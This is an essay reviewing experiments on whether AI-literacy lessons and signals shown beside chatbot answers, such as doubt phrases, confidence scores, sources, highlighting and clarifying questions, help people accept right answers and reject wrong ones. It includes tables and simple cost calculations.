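*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) is an early experiment on how teaching people about machine learning affects their reliance on it. Zhou and colleagues report that such tutorials can reduce overreliance, but that the effects vary across tasks and users. In 2021, Chiang and Yin tested a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. According to Puppart and Aru, it significantly reduced overreliance. Unlike a general disclaimer, the text gave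 readers a way to identify the cases that needed checking.

Puppart and Aru also report that a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which would mean that it helped readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They got a different result in their own experiment, in which they randomly assigned Estonian students in their final school year to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or the same introduction followed by a lesson. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of fabrications, and gave tips on using it. The students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real answer from GPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong.

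| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 students) | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Introduction and lesson (19 students) | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Students' acceptance of right answers fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in their acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them find the errors. Those who had the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations.

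The trial had only 36 students, too few to rule out a useful effect. Students varied so much that reliably detecting a ten-point fall in overreliance would take about 130 in each group. The researchers also excluded five people for reading the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which may have left the lesson group with more conscientious students than the other group. When students rejected a wrong answer, they went on to find the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, and a lesson on chatbots cannot make up for having no better way to answer the question.

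### Teaching people which questions are risky

Better evidence for a selective effect comes from *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with six members of the public to design an animation of less than four minutes and seven images with the same content. Both explained what ChatGPT can and cannot do, and which health questions are riskier to ask it. The researchers then tested the animation and images on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. A control group saw a poster on healthy eating.

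Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT certain questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Some were general knowledge questions, such as what gout is, and others were requests for personal advice, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| Group | Lower-risk questions | Higher-risk questions | Trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 3.94 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
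| Images | 3.90 | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Healthy eating poster | 3.89 | 3.12 | 3.17 |

Trust fell in both groups that saw the lesson, but people remained just as willing to ask the lower-risk questions. This result is much closer to what a message should achieve than a general fall in trust would be. It suggests that people can apply a simple distinction between kinds of question if they are given one.

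The trial measured intentions immediately after the lesson, though, and people do not always act on their intentions. It also tested the distinction the lesson had just taught, so participants may just have been following instructions. The researchers classed questions as risky based on whether they would usually need a clinician's interpretation, rather than on how often ChatGPT got them wrong. They based the lesson on ChatGPT as it was between late 2023 and May 2024, so if newer chatbots interpret blood tests well, advice to avoid asking about them could make people trust chatbots too little.

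Ayre and colleagues varied the format but not the content, so the trial cannot show which part of the lesson worked. The animation did better than the images on higher-risk questions, trust and knowledge. But the website kept the animation group on the page for the full 3 minutes 40 seconds and the image group for only one minute, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active format, in which people play the part of a language model going through training. Among 313 US adults, those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Self-ratings are weak evidence that people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The Estonian students also felt better informed after their lesson, but it did not improve their ability to do this.

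### Workshops and courses

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a brief AI-literacy workshop for middle-school students, who then used a language model to solve science problems. Some of the prompts they saw left out information the model needed. Workshop students were less likely than a control group to accept these prompts. They also asked more follow-up questions when the first prompt was likely to produce an inadequate answer. Their judgements of whether an answer was right depended more on how complete the prompt was.

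These students had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The skill they practised also counters the belief that a chatbot will ask for whatever it needs, so the result is relevant to adults who leave out a symptom. However, their final scores on the problems were only modestly better than the control group's, and both groups still scored low. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* also warns against reading the results as evidence of lasting learning.

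A chatbot's errors can still mislead people after twenty hours of teaching. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed an AI-literacy course of that length. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and those doctors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who received suggestions without errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial does not show how much it helped, and doctors without it might have done even worse.

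### What a test of a message must measure

A trial that measures only trust, or only the acceptance of wrong answers, cannot distinguish a useful message from one that makes people doubt everything. It has to record both H, the share of right answers that people accept, and F, the share of wrong answers that they accept. Signal detection theory, which Peters and Scharlau recommend for studying reliance, separates discrimination from caution. Applied to the acceptance of answers, its standard formulas are:

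d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The z function converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a higher c means they accept fewer answers of both kinds. In the Estonian trial, the group averages give a d′ of 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it, and a c of −0.51 without it and −0.15 with it. The students who had the lesson were more cautious, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

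The effect of extra caution depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the Estonian trial, and check every answer they do not accept. Suppose also that checking always works and means a loss of 3 units per answer, while an unnoticed error means a loss of 12 units, as in the earlier examples. The table shows the total loss over 100 answers.

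| Wrong answers in 100 | Loss without the lesson | Loss with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 430 | 424 |
| 20 | 206 | 236 |
| 5 | 95 | 142 |

The lesson slightly reduces the loss when 50 answers are wrong, as in the experiment, but increases it by half when only five are wrong, because people spend so much effort checking correct answers. Researchers who plant many errors to save time should also estimate their message's effect at a realistic error rate.

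Measuring only whether people accept an answer doesn't show why a message worked or failed. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording separately whether people doubted an answer, whether they tried to check it, whether the check succeeded, and whether they finally relied on the answer. People who doubt a wrong answer but never check it may need a quicker way to check, while those who check and still miss the error may need a better source. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* suggests also tracking where people look, though someone can look at a mistake for a long time without recognising it.

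A message can also change which questions people ask a chatbot, as the Australian lesson appeared to do. A trial that gives everyone the same answers could not measure this effect, so participants should have some choice about when to use the chatbot.

No one knows how long these effects last. The trials of risk cards and short lessons generally measured them within minutes, and people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop noticing it. A better trial would test people again several weeks later, with new questions and no reminder of the card or lesson. It would also compare the card or lesson with the existing disclaimer, and give the comparison group something unrelated to read for the same length of time.

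Companies are well placed to run such trials because they can show different messages to different users. In 2023, Cleaveland and Newman urged them to keep measuring whether their risk messages work. A company's records could show whether users open more of the cited pages after a new message, but someone would also have to check which answers were right to find out whether users open those pages when an answer is wrong.

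## Whether signals shown beside an answer improve reliance

A signal beside an answer, such as a phrase of doubt, a link or a highlighted word, can apply to that answer alone, and people see it as they decide whether to check. A lesson given before they ask a question can only describe which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. In principle, good signals could turn user A, who is equally confident in every answer, into user B, who knows which ones are risky. But in experiments, signals have more often made people a little more or less trusting of every answer.

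### Doubt expressed in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group's answers expressed no doubt.

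Participants agreed with the engine 81% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 75% of the time when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. Their accuracy was 64% in the first group and 73% in the second. These averages imply that the first group accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers and the second about half, while both accepted nearly all of the right ones. When the doubt was worded impersonally, agreement was 78% and accuracy was 68%, neither significantly different from the group that saw no doubt.

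Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, suggests first-person phrases for expressing doubt and cites this study. But the study did not find a significant difference in agreement or accuracy between first-person and impersonal wording. Within each group, the gap in agreement between answers with and without doubt was larger for impersonal wording (71% and 85%) than for first-person wording (73% and 80%). The two wordings differed more clearly in people's willingness to use the system, which was 2.91 out of 5 after first-person doubt and 3.36 after impersonal doubt. Companies that want people to come back therefore have a reason to avoid first-person wording.

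The researchers added the doubt at random, so it gave no clue to which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were right about as often on answers with doubt (76%) as on those without (74%). The phrases probably kept reminding people that the engine could be wrong. People in this group reported searching the web for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of the others. Searching made sense because the group without AI got 74% of the questions right and took less time. Doubt that matched the model's real confidence should work better than random doubt, as Steyvers and colleagues found in a simulation.

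Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Every figure in the paper's list is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But if almost nobody relies on an answer that begins "I'm not sure", a chatbot that uses the phrase too readily will lead people to reject many correct answers.

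### Confidence scores and labels

Showing a numeric confidence score beside an answer can make people more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. Those who saw a model's answer were right 69% of the time and 78% confident. Those who also saw the model's stated confidence were right 70% of the time and 85% confident. The score therefore increased overconfidence from about 9 percentage points to about 15.

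Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied "factuality indicators", features that help users judge whether an answer is true. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

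Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, and the experiment measured opinions rather than reliance. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

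### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each. A fictional chatbot answered half of the questions incorrectly. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

Without explanations or sources, people accepted 67% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. They accepted wrong answers more often because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised both figures, to 78% and 83%. Sources had the effect a good signal should have, raising acceptance of right answers to 73% and lowering acceptance of wrong ones to 68%.

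Sources had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Chatbots also produce links that do not support the claim, which would probably help less and could make a wrong answer look better supported.

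In everyday conversations, chatbots refer to evidence far more often than they link to it. In the logs that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. Some logs may have lost links that users could see, so the real difference may be smaller.

Some wrong answers contradict themselves. In the experiment with sources, one explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest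 using software to find and highlight contradictions, but this would not help with the many false answers that are consistent.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A long answer can mix well-known facts with guesses, and a single score for the whole answer hides the difference. Highlighting marks the doubtful parts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports that highlighting reduced overreliance when Spatharioti and colleagues tested it in an AI search tool. But in Bo, Wan and Anderson's own trial, which also tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting affected reliance less than the other two signals did, and it worsened people's impressions of the advice.

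Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared uncertainty signals at three levels of detail. They gave 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were wrong half the time. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, and another saw a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw red shading behind individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability. The fourth group saw no signal. Everyone could open links or search the web.

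The shading made people accept more of the model's answers, both right (from 83% to 89%) and wrong (from 52% to 57%). This may be because the unshaded words reassured readers. With a score for the whole answer, people accepted fewer right answers (77%) and slightly more wrong ones (55%), though this change could be due to chance. None of the three signals improved accuracy.

People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no signal. Villavicencio and colleagues are concerned that such scores discourage independent checking. However, these participants searched on 34% of the questions where the model was wrong and only 16% of those where it was right. They were also about as accurate as people with no signal, so they may have saved effort without losing much.

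### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept an answer. An interface can delay the answer, ask users to commit to their own answer first, or give hints instead of a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021, before chatbots were common. According to Biswas and Lin, the evidence shows that these designs may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

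The third signal in the trial by Bo and colleagues was an implicit answer, which gave people GPT-4o's guidance without a direct answer, so they had to work out what it recommended. They became better at relying on their own judgement when it was the better choice, in both the logic and the estimation tasks, but they also took significantly longer. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions.

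All participants in this trial, including those who saw no signal, had to answer each question themselves before seeing the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, so the trial measured what the signals added for people who had already thought about the question. The signals might work differently for someone who reads the chatbot's answer first.

Forcing slows people down on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it makes most sense where errors cause large losses. In the earlier example, user A accepts 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and loses 240 units. Suppose a forced pause takes 1 unit of effort per answer and helps A notice half of the errors, which A then checks. A loses 100 units to the pauses, 30 to the ten checks and 120 to the ten remaining errors, for a total of 250, which is slightly worse than without the pauses. If each unnoticed error loses A 20 units instead of 12,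 the pauses are worthwhile, because A's total loss falls from 400 to 330.

### Clarifying questions

Many people may expect a chatbot to ask for any information it needs. Chatbots increasingly do, which should make their answers suit the user better, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that being asked can also make people less careful. In the study, 180 people each completed three everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. In each task, an assistant recommended an option that was supposed to meet several stated requirements. One of the three recommendations met them all, and the other two each broke one. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences.

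People who had answered the questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations and 52% of the faulty ones without changes, while the others accepted 61% and 39%. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their recommendations matched preferences they had just stated, while the other group got options chosen at random. But the better match did not justify overlooking a broken requirement.

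People accepted faulty recommendations more often when the error was in a part of the task the questions had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). In one task, the assistant could recommend a suitable smart lock to people who said they wanted to install it themselves, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive and the deadline was one week. The questions did not raise people's general trust in the assistant, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

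Zheng and colleagues note that people tend to dislike designs that make them deliberate. Clarifying questions, by contrast, made people more satisfied and less careful. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction could therefore easily choose the wrong design.

### A warm tone

A chatbot's tone can affect whether people accept its answer, even though tone has nothing to do with accuracy. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants used a neutral chatbot and the rest used a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis to the same facts. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The warm tone therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot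 in general.

The signal did not change whether participants checked the answers, which was largely a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. A signal that only prompts people to check may therefore have little effect on those who always check or never do.

### The trade-off between overreliance and underreliance

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without each signal. The figures in the first row are approximate because they were calculated from the published averages.

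| Signal | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 95% → 98% | 67% → 52% |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Score for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |
| Score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 82% | 52% → 52% |
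| Shaded words | Villavicencio and colleagues | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues | 61% → 76% | 39% → 52% |

Only first-person expressions of doubt and sources reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. In both experiments, people could check answers, either on the web or in the linked pages. People who can only accept or reject a doubtful answer will often reject a right one. Checking takes some effort but may prevent this. In the trial by Bo and colleagues, which used tasks that people could not look up, the signals tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad.

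How much underreliance is acceptable depends on how often the chatbot is right. Kim and colleagues also tested showing sources together with an explanation, and people accepted 80% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones. When half of the chatbot's answers are right, removing the explanation and leaving only the sources raises the share of questions people get right from 52% to 53%. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, removing the explanation would lower that share from 74% to 69%.

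### The detector behind the signal

Doubt, scores and highlighting all require something to estimate which answers or passages are likely to be wrong. Suppose a detector flags a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the user checks every flagged answer. With 80 right and 20 wrong answers, a check that costs 3 units and an unnoticed error that costs 12, the checks cost 3 × (80f + 20s) and prevent losses of 12 × 20s. Following the flags is better than checking nothing when

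f < 0.75 × s

Flags placed at random fail this test because f and s are equal. A detector that flagged the answers user B doubts would catch 16 of the 20 errors (s = 0.8) and flag 10 of the 80 right answers (f = 0.125). It would reduce the loss from 240 to 126.

If the chatbot improves to 95 right answers in 100 while the detector stays the same, a user who checks nothing loses 60 units and one who follows the flags loses 59.6, so the detector barely helps. It still catches four errors in five, but about three quarters of its flags are now false alarms. As chatbots improve, detectors have to produce fewer false alarms to remain worth following.

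Current detectors also rely on flawed inputs. Models often overstate their confidence, and the word probabilities behind shading measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be true. Predicting what the user will need to change may be better. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished tasks faster when software highlighted the code they were likely to edit.

### What people must know to read a signal

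Even a perfect detector helps little if people misunderstand its output. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer. "So I wouldn't need to do that," this person said. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

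These readings lead to different decisions. Someone who takes "85% confident" as the chance of being right should still check the restaurant's opening hours, where the break-even level was 90%, but someone who takes it to mean "already verified" would not check them, or even the appeal deadline. Verbal expressions of confidence are no clearer, since participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues agreed only moderately about how much confidence different wordings conveyed.

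Highlighting requires more background knowledge. Bo and colleagues note that users must know that the highlighting shows uncertainty about individual tokens rather than about the meaning of a claim. Users must also know that an unmarked passage can be false, because even a good detector misses some errors.

A short lesson could explain how to read these signals, and the signals could then mark the particular answers to check, which a lesson can't do. None of these experiments compared a signal alone with the same signal plus an explanation of how to read it. Sources may need the least explanation because people already know what a web page is, but they still have to learn to open the page and look for the claim.
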